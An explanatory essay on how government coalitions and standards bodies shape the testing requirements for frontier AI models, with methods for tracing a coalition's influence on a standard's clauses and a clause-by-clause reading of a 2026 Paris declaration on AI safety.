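# How government coalitions shape the tests that standards require of frontier AI models

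## What standards bodies, government coalitions and verification requirements are

A technical standard is a document, approved by a recognised body, that sets rules, guidance or methods for common use. Standards set paper sizes and the way laboratories test fire doors, and committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Much of the argument over standards for these models is about testing: what a developer has to test for, how, who checks the result, and what happens if the result is bad.

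Governments mostly influence these standards without writing them. Their leaders sign declarations at summits, their testing institutes agree on methods, and their countries' delegations argue over drafts in committee. A coalition is a group of governments that coordinates its positions in any of these ways, with or without a treaty.

A recent example is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. Its supporters ask for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification" (quoted in Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Twenty-two leaders supported the call, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight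 of frontier AI models*, 2026). Both "standards" and "verification" can mean several things, so a reader can't tell what the leaders asked for without distinguishing those meanings.

### Who approves a document, and whom it binds

AI governance instruments are usually divided into hard law and soft law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) classifies statutes and government regulations as hard law, and standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles as soft law. This division is too coarse for tracing a testing requirement, because a summit communiqué and an ISO standard both count as soft law although they are produced through completely different procedures.

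| Document | Who approves it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Heads of government or ministers, sometimes company chiefs as well | Nobody in law; the signatories, politically |
| Government guidance | The agency or institute that issues it | Nobody, unless a law or contract demands it |
| Formal standard | The members of a standards body, by a published procedure | Nobody, unless a law or contract demands it |
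| Code of practice | Varies: a regulator, an industry group or a standards body | Usually whoever signs up to it |
| Law | A legislature, or an executive agency under its legal powers | Everyone within its scope |

Declarations can resemble contracts without being binding. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with the heads of ten AI companies and four civil-society organisations, according to the list in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models. But the text is non-binding, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that it was not yet clear how the commitments would be enforced.

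Guidance is quick to issue, but it can also lose its backing quickly. A 2023 US executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and a new administration revoked the order in January 2025, as Faveri and colleagues recount.

A formal standard takes more work to approve. ISO, the largest of the international standards bodies, aims for consensus, which it defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This doesn't require unanimity, but a determined minority can still delay approval considerably. The finished standard is voluntary. World trade rules also treat standards as voluntary, and the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, describes them as documents "with which compliance is voluntary",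 in contrast to technical regulations. A standard's contents can become compulsory when policymakers cite it in regulation, even if its wording stays the same.

The label "code of practice" needs the most care because it is used for different kinds of document. ISO's guide to its publications counts codes of practice as one form of standard. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade contains a "Code of Good Practice" that is addressed to standards bodies and does not cover products. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is written for model developers and depends on a law, the EU AI Act. Readers who see the phrase therefore have to look up who approved the document.

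### The organisations and the coalitions

Six names come up constantly:

- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental organisation whose members are national standards bodies, one per country.
- IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, does the same kind of work for electrical and electronic technology.
- SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes international AI standards.
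- CEN-CENELEC is shorthand for two European standards organisations, which are writing the standards meant to support the EU AI Act.
- ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is a UN agency that also writes technical standards, in a more political setting.
- NIST is the US government's measurement and standards agency, and houses CAISI, its centre for AI testing.

The United States is represented in ISO by ANSI, a private association, rather than by NIST, a government agency. The American member's position is therefore not necessarily the government's, which matters when someone says that the US government got what it wanted in a committee.

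Government coalitions take several forms, the most visible being groups of countries that sign summit declarations. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which included a commitment to "promote the development and adoption of international standards". A summit group can agree on such a commitment in weeks, but it has no process for writing a test.

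AI safety institutes are state-backed technical bodies, and some, such as the UK's, evaluate models themselves. Since December 2025, their network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members can compare methods and publish what they agree on, but none of this is a formal standard.

Blocs within standards committees are harder to see because they may have no name or list of members. National delegations in ISO and IEC have equal votes, so countries that agree on a common position before a meeting can have more influence than any of them has alone. Regional bodies are more closely tied to the law. CEN-CENELEC, for example, works for a European market with its own legislation. Under the Vienna Agreement, ISO and CEN share information, attend each other's meetings and collaborate on standards, so drafts can pass from either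 one to the other.

One government can belong to several of these at once. Canada signed the Seoul, September and Paris texts, has a safety institute, and takes part in SC 42 through its national body. The statement "Canada supports independent testing" could therefore refer to a prime minister's signature, a laboratory's method or a delegation's vote, which are very different levels of support.

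### Two senses of verification

Engineers use "verification" narrowly. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". NIST's glossary includes the same definition, taken from an ISO standard on quality management. Under this definition, a laboratory that tests a model when nobody has written down a requirement is measuring the model, which is useful, but it isn't verifying anything. Engineers use a separate term, validation, for checking whether the requirement was sensible in the first place.

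Diplomats use "verification" to mean something closer to arms inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists whose views are not necessarily the UN's, defines it as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. One party has made a promise, and another, possibly a rival, wants to know whether it was kept. The brief suggests using human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that reports on its own use, and protection for whistleblowers.

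The two senses overlap, which is why people mix them up. A state might promise that its companies will test every frontier model, and engineering test results would be part of the proof that it kept the promise. The UN brief lists "the application of specified safety testing" and evaluation results among the claims to verify, alongside the size of a developer's computing resources.

Either kind of verification can happen without the other. If a developer tests its own model against a written requirement, passes and keeps good records, an engineer may consider this good verification, but a rival government has no reason to believe the result. Inspectors who confirm that a data centre holds exactly as many chips as its owner declared have shown that the owner kept its promise, but they still don't know whether the model trained there can hack into a bank.

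Mixing the senses of "verification" also distorts arguments about what is feasible. The UN brief reports that expert estimates for verification through special hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars, at the optimistic end, to "total impossibility". Those estimates concern states that don't trust each other, so they are little help in judging whether an independent laboratory could test a frontier model before release with the developer's cooperation. Equally, a good test laboratory doesn't make a treaty between rivals enforceable.

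### The parts of a verification requirement

A verification requirement is a rule about what somebody must check and how. It has seven parts. The right-hand column gives an invented example of each, for a regulator who worries that criminals will use a new model to break into company networks and wants a test before release.

| Part | Question it answers | The invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What does the checker examine? | The exact version due for release, with the tools and safeguards that customers will get |
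| Method | How? | A tester posing as a low-skilled criminal asks the model to take over 40 simulated company networks, one attempt at each |
| Threshold | What result is acceptable? | Full control of no more than 2 of the 40 networks |
| Checker | Who decides? | A laboratory that the developer neither owns nor selects |
| Access | What can the checker see and use? | Four weeks with the model, plus a description of its safeguards |
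| Evidence | What record remains? | Full logs, the scoring code and a signed report |
| Consequence | What follows from a failure? | No release until the developer improves the safeguards and the laboratory repeats the test |

A 5% limit doesn't settle what counts as a pass unless the rule also specifies how many networks to try. Suppose the model has a true 5% chance of taking over each network, independently of the others. On average it will take over 2 of the 40, which is within the limit, but it will fail the test about 32% of the time by chance. A model twice as dangerous, with a 10% chance at each network, will pass about 22% of the time. This is why JCGM's *verification* entry, in the international vocabulary of measurement, includes a note that the checker should take measurement uncertainty into account where it applies.

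ISO classifies conformity assessment, the process of deciding whether something meets a standard, by who carries it out. Assessment by the manufacturer or supplier is first-party, assessment by a purchaser or user is second-party, and assessment by someone independent is third-party. Readers therefore can't tell from the statement "the model underwent a conformity assessment" who assessed it.

Evaluators' access to the model tends to get less attention than it deserves. The same laboratory with the same 40 networks could reach a different answer if the developer gave it only two days and a public chat window. The September leaders' statement does better than many texts on this point, since it says independent evaluators should have enough access to assess potential risks, but somebody still has to decide how much is enough. And if a rule attaches no consequence to the test result, the developer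 can publish a terrible score and release the model the next day.

### From declaration to audit

On the usual account, a requirement like this one develops in steps. Leaders declare that frontier models need testing for cyber misuse. Public institutes issue guidance with a method. A standards committee turns the guidance into a standard, a legislature or regulator cites the standard in law, and an auditor checks whether a company has complied. The parts of the requirement tend to arrive in the same order. A declaration may specify little more than what to test, the guidance adds the method, and only the law adds a legal consequence.

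The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade "strongly encourages" members to base their measures on international standards, according to the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* page, and under its code, standards bodies are to build on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A coalition that gets its method into an ISO standard therefore gains some influence over countries outside it.

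Many cases skip a step or reverse the order. New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools went more or less straight from statute to audit, barring employers from using such a tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the previous year. The EU passed its AI Act and left CEN-CENELEC to write supporting standards afterwards. The September 2026 declaration called for common standards years after SC 42 had started publishing them.

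Companies can also adopt a practice before governments ask for it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. METR's original review, in August 2024, found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (to help with a cyberattack, for instance) at which extra precautions apply. If a government later asks for thresholds, it may have taken the idea from another government, from these companies, or from researchers whose work both it and the companies had read. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) observes that recent proposals for managing frontier AI risk draw on both company frameworks and formal standards but often leave the relation between them implicit, which makes it harder to trace where a requirement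 came from.

### Why frontier models strain the route

The main problem is speed. ISO offers committees tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months to publication. Under its guide for delegates, the draft that goes out for enquiry is due after 8 months on the shortest track and 24 on the longest. According to the UN brief, the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade. At that rate, training compute would grow eightfold during the fastest ISO project and 64-fold during the slowest. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a set of 40 simulated networks that was hard when the committee first met could easily be trivial by the time the standard was published.

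Revising standards is also slow. Standards bodies generally review their standards at least once every five years, and AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* predicts that AI standards will need more frequent updates. A committee can start a revision at any time, but each revision still needs experts, drafts and votes.

One response is to write standards that go out of date slowly, by describing how a company should manage risk without specifying the test. Ziosi and colleagues compared international risk management standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, and their findings are consistent with this approach. The standards are strong on assigning responsibilities and on requiring companies to justify the criteria they choose, but they are often abstract and rarely mention third-party evaluation or stress-testing. The company frameworks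 contain thresholds and triggers for evaluation, but they often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is, and they let the company decide how much to disclose. A developer could therefore comply fully with a general risk standard that leaves two of the seven parts, the method and the threshold, for somebody else to fill in.

The other response is to publish a lighter kind of document. ISO publishes Technical Specifications when a subject is still developing or when immediate agreement on a full standard is impossible, and Publicly Available Specifications when the market needs something urgently. A Publicly Available Specification lasts at most six years before ISO converts or withdraws it. International Workshop Agreements, another fast option, come from workshops outside the usual committees and reflect only the participants' consensus.

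## What would show that a coalition influenced a standard

A coalition has influenced a standard if the standard would have been different without it. A standard can resemble a coalition's document for other reasons. For example, anyone who writes instructions for testing whether a model can break into a network will mention tasks, tools and numbers of attempts, even if they haven't read anyone else's instructions.

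Influence can be documented, probable or not shown. It is documented when the later text or its authors name the earlier text as a source for identifiable content. It is probable when distinctive content, dates and participants match, and no common source explains the match better. It is not shown when somebody merely claims it or when similarity is the only evidence, though it may still be real.

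### Tracing a clause to its sources

In an invented case, a coalition of testing institutes publishes guidance in March 2025 recommending that evaluators record how many attempts a model gets at each task. An ISO/IEC standard published in November 2026 includes a clause requiring much the same thing. A researcher works through six steps to find out whether the coalition influenced the clause.

| Step | What it needs | Where to look |
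|---|---|---|
| Fix the exact clause | Wording, clause number and edition | The published standard |
| List earlier texts | Anything older on the same point, including company and academic work | Bibliographies, standards catalogues, company safety frameworks |
| Date the drafts | The first version that contains the clause | Catalogue entries, public enquiry drafts, committee newsletters |
| Identify shared people | Authors and delegates who worked on both texts | Acknowledgements, committee pages, meeting reports |
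| Compare wording and structure | Full text of both documents | The documents and their successive drafts |
| Test rival explanations | Evidence that the rivals would lead you to expect and influence wouldn't, or the reverse | Comment records, interviews, the other texts on the list |

The exact wording matters because committees choose their verbs carefully. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in European standards "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, and that drafters classify each clause as normative or informative. In the invented case, the standard requires what the guidance only recommended. Even if the coalition supplied the idea, someone on the committee made it compulsory for anyone claiming to follow the standard, and that person may have had no connection to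 the coalition.

The list of earlier texts has to cover several committees because their work overlaps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes three documents on AI cybersecurity, from SC 42, CEN-CENELEC and the European telecommunications body ETSI, that overlap in content but follow different timelines. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) says that CEN-CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, can adopt ISO/IEC standards directly. A clause in a European standard may therefore have been developed entirely in SC 42, which is an ISO/IEC committee.

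Dates are the easiest evidence to misread. If a working draft of January 2025 already contained the clause about attempts, then guidance published in March can't have been its source, even if the finished standard came out later. ISO's online catalogue gives dated stage codes for each project (40.20 marks the start of the enquiry ballot) but not the text. The enquiry draft, which national bodies open to public comment, is usually the first version that outsiders can read, and by then the committee may have been at work for two years. The coalition may also have shared its guidance before publishing it. If it circulated a draft in November 2024, the January working draft no longer rules out its influence.

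Government guidance often lists its authors, but ISO and IEC standards don't. If a delegate worked on both the guidance and the standard, that person could have brought text from the guidance to the standards committee, but could also have carried the committee's ideas into the guidance.

The best single source is usually the comment record. National bodies comment on ISO and IEC drafts in a standard form that lists the clause, the objection, the proposed change and the committee's decision. An entry showing that a delegation proposed the clause, cited the coalition's guidance and had the proposal accepted is stronger evidence than any textual comparison. The original proposal for a new project can be as useful. For ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a series on AI testing, the first document to check is one country's proposal.

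The most useful similarities between two texts are those that two committees would be unlikely to produce independently, such as an odd ordering of items, an unexplained exception or, best of all, the same mistake, such as a wrong cross-reference. A shared definition is weaker evidence if it is a sensible one, because two committees can easily arrive at it separately.

### The rival explanations

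The rival explanation that most needs investigating in this field is a common source. If the clause in both the guidance and the standard came from a company's safety framework, the two will match closely even though neither influenced the other. The common source can also be a member of the coalition. Suppose NAAIMES guidance repeats a method from NIST AI 800-2, a US guidance document, and the American delegation brings the same method to SC 42. The United States may well have influenced the standard, but the coalition added nothing unless its version differed from the American one or its backing won support from other delegations.

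A coalition and a standards body are more likely to arrive at the same requirement independently when there are few sensible alternatives. Any competent tester would want to know how many attempts the model got, so both might require evaluators to report it. If both required evaluators to allow exactly seven attempts, the match would be harder to explain by coincidence.

Influence can also run from the standards committee to governments. Delegates who have spent a year on a committee draft may take its wording home to their government's testing institute, which then publishes first because guidance is quicker to approve than a standard. Anyone relying on publication dates would wrongly conclude that the institute's guidance had shaped the standard.

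Finally, the same few company experts may have helped with both texts. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* reports that most participation in European AI standards comes from large multinationals that can afford teams of experienced specialists, while NGOs, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. If the same companies also advise the testing institutes, that overlap could explain why the institutes' text and the committee's text agree.

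More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a coalition can be the source of a clause's subject and a company the source of its wording. In a 2019 addendum to *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations in general don't always exclude one another. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) suggest splitting such a mixture into separate options, which here would run from "mostly the coalition" through "both about equally" to "mostly the company". Researchers can then ask which option the evidence favours.

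### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to explain a single case by looking for evidence that distinguishes between its possible causes. According to *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, process tracing tests can help to establish that an initial event took place, that an outcome followed, and that the event caused the outcome. People who claim that a coalition influenced a standard often prove the first two by citing a declaration and the published standard, but assume that one caused the other.

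Collier describes four tests, which differ in what can be concluded from finding the evidence and from not finding it. The last column shows how each test applies to standards.

| Test | If the evidence is there | If it isn't | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The claim stays in play | The claim is eliminated | The coalition's text was circulating before the clause entered any draft |
| Smoking gun | The claim is confirmed | The claim is somewhat weaker | A comment record shows the committee accepting the clause from the coalition's text |
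| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly stronger | The claim is slightly weaker | A coalition member runs the committee's secretariat |
| Doubly decisive | The claim is confirmed and its rivals eliminated | The claim is eliminated | A complete record of who proposed the clause and where they got it |

In social science, a single piece of evidence is rarely doubly decisive, so researchers usually have to combine weaker pieces. For a claim about a standard, it makes sense to start with the hoop test, because checking dates is quick and a claim that fails needs no further investigation.

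Fairfield and Charman would drop the four categories, because evidence supports a claim by degree rather than by type. The dating example supports their view, since whether a January working draft rules out the coalition's influence depends on how sure anyone can be that no earlier draft of the guidance was circulating. Collier himself calls the distinctions a useful heuristic that people shouldn't take rigidly. The categories are useful for planning a search, but it is better to weigh the resulting evidence by degree.

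### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule gives those degrees. In its odds form:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)*

Before reading the standard, a researcher might put the probability that the coalition influenced the clause at 0.30, which is odds of 3 to 7. She then finds the phrase "attempts permitted for each task" in both the coalition's guidance and the standard. She judges that the phrase had a 60% chance of appearing in the standard if the committee worked from the guidance and a 10% chance if it didn't. Because the phrase is six times as likely under influence, the odds rise to 18 to 7, which is a probability of 0.72.

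Then she learns that a company published a testing framework in 2024 containing the same phrase. She chose 10% assuming that a committee without the guidance would have had to think of the phrase itself. If there was a fair chance that the committee was reading the company's framework, the figure might be 30%. The phrase is then only twice as likely with influence as without it, so the odds of influence fall to 0.86 and the probability to 0.46.

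Listing the rival explanations separately is clearer. Here "no influence" splits into independent drafting and a common source, with numbers that average to the same 30%.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of the phrase | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition influence | 0.30 | 60% | 0.46 |
| Common source | 0.28 | 60% | 0.43 |
| Independent drafting | 0.42 | 10% | 0.11 |

The shared phrase makes independent drafting very unlikely, but it doesn't change the relative odds that the wording came from the coalition or from the company. More shared phrases of the same kind wouldn't change them. The researcher needs evidence that the two explanations predict differently, such as a comment record or a detail that appears in the coalition's guidance but not in the company's framework.

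This is why Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing a claim with named rivals rather than just with its negation. In their example, a murder suspect's glove found at the scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. With the original sixfold ratio, someone who began at 0.10 would end at 0.40, and someone who began at 0.50 would end at 0.86. Fairfield and Charman accept starting with equal probabilities for all the rivals, trying several starting points, or publishing only the ratios and letting readers supply their own starting probabilities. They also warn that assigning such numbers in qualitative research is substantially arbitrary. I'd use the 0.72 to find out what two people disagree about.

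Double counting can easily distort the estimate. Two shared phrases from the same paragraph are not independent evidence, because a committee that copied one would probably have copied the other. Multiplying the odds by six for each phrase would raise the probability in the first example from 0.30 to 0.94 based on a single act of copying.

### Measuring shared wording

Text overlap here means the share of the later text's five-word sequences that also occur in the earlier text. A sequence starts at every word except the last four, so a passage of *n* words contains *n* − 4 sequences.

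Suppose the coalition's guidance reads, "The evaluator should record the number of attempts permitted for each task before testing begins." The standard reads, "The laboratory shall record the number of attempts permitted for each task and report the result." The standard's sentence has 16 words, and so 12 five-word sequences. The two sentences share the nine words from "record" to "task", which contain five of those sequences, so the overlap is 5 out of 12, or 42%.

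If the committee had written "Before a test starts, the laboratory shall note how many tries the model gets at every task", the overlap would be zero, even though the instruction is almost the same. A low score is therefore poor evidence against influence.

High scores can also mislead, because standards are full of stock phrases such as "in accordance with the requirements of", so the researcher needs a baseline. Suppose the whole clause has 404 words, or 400 five-word sequences, and the guidance contains 72 of them, an overlap of 18%. The researcher compares the same clause with ten unrelated standards, each about as long as the guidance, and finds an average overlap of 12%, only six points lower. She then discards every match that also appears in any of the ten standards, which leaves 22 sequences. If those 22 form a single run of 26 words about recording attempts, somebody very probably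 copied the wording. If they are scattered across the clause, they may be ordinary testing vocabulary, and she should run a second baseline using AI documents that have no connection with the coalition.

In *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, Citron and Ginsparg (2014) compared all the scientific articles deposited in a large online archive between 1991 and 2012 to find reused text. They inferred a baseline for accepted reuse, which they described as perhaps surprisingly permissive.

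The best-known study to measure state influence through text overlap is Allee and Lugg's *Who wrote the rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?* (2016). It compared that trade agreement with 74 earlier ones that its members had signed since 1995, matching sequences of six or more words. On average, 44.7% of the text of earlier US agreements reappeared word for word in the new one, compared with 33.1% for Australia, the second highest, and 23.5% for Mexico, the lowest. Allowing near matches raised the US figure only to 47.7%. Most pairs of earlier agreements shared less than 25% of their content.

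Their percentages are shares of the earlier text, while the measure used here is a share of the standard, so the two aren't comparable. If a committee copies all of a four-page guide into a 200-page standard, the overlap is 100% by their measure and about 2% by this one.

Allee and Lugg's study also shows that matching wording can come from a common source. When they removed the bilateral agreements that Peru, Chile, Australia and Singapore had signed with the United States, those countries' scores dropped by about two or three points, because some of what looked like Peruvian wording, for example, was American. Shared wording can also come from older texts. *The Presence of the World Trade Organization within Preferential Trade Agreements* found that WTO text made up half or even three-quarters of the language in some articles of trade agreements.

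Software can detect some paraphrasing. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) compared members' speeches with lobby groups' documents by converting both into numerical representations of meaning. It also used a model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, but the model classified most pairs as neither. Reading a coalition's text alongside the standard is probably still better for checking a single clause.

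### Assigning a grade

Each clause is graded separately, because a committee can take one clause from a coalition and write the others itself. The documented grade requires evidence that links the guidance to identifiable content, such as a note at the clause, a line in the comment record or a statement by the drafters. A bibliography entry is not enough, because it shows only that somebody in the committee knew of the guidance. A minister's speech claiming credit does not count as a statement by the drafters.

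A claim of influence is graded "probable" only if it meets four conditions. The content must be distinctive, the coalition's version must have circulated first, particular people or national bodies must have been in a position to carry it into the committee, and the researcher must have looked for a common source and found none that explains the match better. If any of these is missing, the researcher has not shown influence, however striking the resemblance. If the clause existed before anyone in the coalition had written on the subject, the claim is wrong and doesn't need a grade.

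In the invented case, suppose the clause is missing from a working draft of January 2025 but appears in the enquiry draft that September. Suppose also that two people who wrote the guidance sat in the working group, the texts share the run of 26 words, and a proper search finds no older source. The grade is then probable influence. A comment citing the guidance would raise it to documented. If the 26 words turn up in the company's 2024 framework and nothing else points to the coalition, the grade is unshown.

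A probability can't replace these rules. The 0.72 in the first calculation was based on one phrase, with no information about participants and no search for other sources, so it wouldn't have justified a grade of "probable".

### What researchers have measured

Much of the quantitative work on influence over technical standards concerns companies at 3GPP, the partnership that writes specifications for mobile networks. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) developed measures of firms' ability to influence 3GPP's outcomes. A panel study, *Competing through cooperation*, suggests that firms in outside technical consortia contribute significantly more to new specifications, and that a firm at the centre of the committees can then shape the result further through change requests. If government coalitions work at all like this, much of their influence comes from meetings held outside the standards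 body.

Simpler studies count contributions. Figures from ABI Research, reproduced in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *ABI Research* (2023), put Huawei first for 5G standards, with 15,266 approved contributions out of 43,753. Qualcomm (2022), a competitor with an interest in the ranking, objects that minutes commonly list technical contributions as "noted" or "not treated" even when those contributions support a decision, because the real discussion often takes place outside the written process. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to counting a government's submissions.

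Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, studied whether personal qualities or employers determine who becomes a working group chair. They collected 310,685 attendance records covering 43,209 people at 3GPP and the IETF, which writes internet standards. Experience and expertise mattered most. Working for a leading company also helped, but the effect was significant only at the IETF, where people take part as individuals, and not at 3GPP, where they represent member organisations. Baron and Kanevskaia disclose that Qualcomm and Intel have helped fund the research centre behind the study. The results concern who becomes chair and don't show how chairs affect the content of a standard.

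The available numbers on states mostly measure their presence in standards bodies. SESEC's *Participation in ISO* counted China as a participating member of 732 ISO committees and subcommittees in November 2021, ahead of the UK with 714 and Germany with 703, but cautioned that participation doesn't necessarily lead to influence. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* used more than two decades of ISO and IEC data and found that China had increased its leadership positions in technical committees by a factor of between five and 17.

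One large study found less state influence than these figures might suggest. The political scientists Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews. They concluded in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that states play little role in international private rulemaking, and that a country's stakeholders benefit from learning about the agenda early and taking a common position. The study predates SC 42 and the AI safety institutes, so its conclusion about states may not apply to frontier models. But a coalition can plausibly help its members get information early and agree on a position.

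Case studies provide more direct evidence of influence on a standard's content. MacroPolo (2021) examined China's leadership of an ISO working group on safety tests for autonomous vehicles. It describes a domestic standards bureaucracy that mirrors the international bodies and helps Chinese representatives arrive with mature proposals. Counting votes or contributions may never reveal this kind of preparation.

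### Gaps in the record

Standards cost money, and the baseline calculation above would have required buying eleven of them. Getting access to committee papers is harder. ISO and IEC generally restrict working drafts and comment records to participants, so outsiders mostly can't see the evidence that would show influence most directly. Failing to find such evidence in public is therefore almost no evidence that a coalition lacked influence. Interviews can supply some of what is missing, although delegates forget things and have reasons to exaggerate their own part.

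Drafting rules can also hide where a clause came from. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* notes that ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC guidelines prohibit standards from addressing legal compliance. A committee may therefore write a clause with a particular law in mind and never mention it. European standards written to support a law have an annex that maps their requirements to legal provisions, but the annex doesn't show who proposed those requirements.

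A coalition's influence is hardest to trace when it keeps something out of a standard. Suppose its members dislike a clause requiring an independent laboratory, and the published standard has no such clause. Measuring text overlap can't reveal their influence because there is no text to compare. If the clause was in the enquiry draft and five national bodies asked for its deletion in identical words, the drafts and comment record would show how it disappeared. But if their delegates talked the working group out of it before the enquiry draft, the public record will look the same as if nobody had ever suggested it.

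## Reading a government declaration for what it requires

Before tracing a testing requirement back to a declaration, readers have to establish that the declaration contained one. To do this, they need to split the text into separate promises and record six things about each: who acts, the verb, the object, who checks, the deadline and the sanction. They also need to record qualifiers such as "where appropriate" next to the words they limit.

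The verb shows whether the signatories have promised anything. Those who "commit" or "agree" to do something have promised to do it. Those who "recognise" or "acknowledge" something have only stated an opinion, and those who will "explore" an idea have only promised to discuss it. The object of the verb can still weaken a promise. For example, a company that commits to establishing a framework for testing its models, rather than to testing them, can comply for a long time by attending meetings, without testing any models.

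A weak main verb can also limit a strong verb that follows it. In the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, developers "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate continuous risk management practices". The developers have agreed only that such a mandate is important, though a reader searching for "must" would count this as a duty.

### The Paris declaration clause by clause

The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This table codes its clauses on testing and shutdown.

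| Object | Who acts | Verb | Who checks | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Policymakers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | Nobody | "building on existing frameworks" |
| Common technical standards | Nobody named | "would be supported by" | Nobody | Conditional wording |
| Standardised publication of findings | "We" | "agree to publish" | Nobody | "Non-sensitive" findings |
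| Compliance with safety standards | "We" | "commit to ensure" | National authorities and independent third parties | Standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Outside evaluation of models | Developers | commit to "support" | Qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | Nobody | Operations "within their control" |

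The table has no columns for deadlines and sanctions because every cell in them would be empty.

The common framework is to cover misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over the model. This roughly settles what to test for. The signatories also "recognize the role" that NAAIMES, the network of government testing institutes, can play in making methods comparable, but they give it no task.

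The second row matters most to anyone tracing a technical standard, and it is the weakest. Common technical standards "would" support the framework, but the declaration doesn't name a standards body or anyone else to write them. BetaKit reported that the signatories had agreed to "develop and adhere to common technical standards", which is a much stronger promise than the one in the declaration.

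The promise to publish findings in a standard format is useful because it could help readers compare results. Suppose one institute reports that a model took over 6 of 40 simulated networks, with one attempt at each, and another reports 20 of 40, with ten attempts at each. Both results could describe the same model, and a common format would at least show the difference in attempts. But the signatories don't say who decides which findings are sensitive, and a developer that never evaluated its model for some risk would have nothing to publish about it. They also agree to create a public repository, but they don't require it to include test protocols or results, saying only that it "could encompass" them.

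The declaration's two clauses on third-party evaluation are in tension. In the first, the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. This is the strongest language in the declaration, but it is unclear who has to do what. "We" includes presidents, companies and, on the Canadian list of signatories, LawZero, a research organisation that can't make OpenAI comply. The standards are also those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so there is nothing to comply with in a country whose authorities have established or recognised none. If an authority later recognised an ISO standard, the promise would cover it without a new declaration.

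The second clause applies to developers alone. They promise without qualification to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they promise to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". If accused of refusing access, a company that currently gives outside testers two days of access through a public chat window could quote this wording to argue that it is already keeping its promise.

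The declaration doesn't define "qualified" or "independent" either. One standard for comparison is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under its conditions, frontier AI companies can't own or govern the evaluating organisation, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. The evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, their findings and the access they had. The Paris wording doesn't rule out an evaluator with a large consulting contract from the developer it is assessing.

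The shutdown clause is the clearest of the six. It isn't qualified by "where appropriate", and it covers training and internal use, which outsiders rarely see. "Within their control" presumably excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded. A larger gap is that developers have to install a mechanism but don't have to say when they would use it or show that it works. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) argues that a checkable answer about control needs a named person, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. Of these, the Paris clause requires only a stop, and it doesn't require that anyone has used or tested it.

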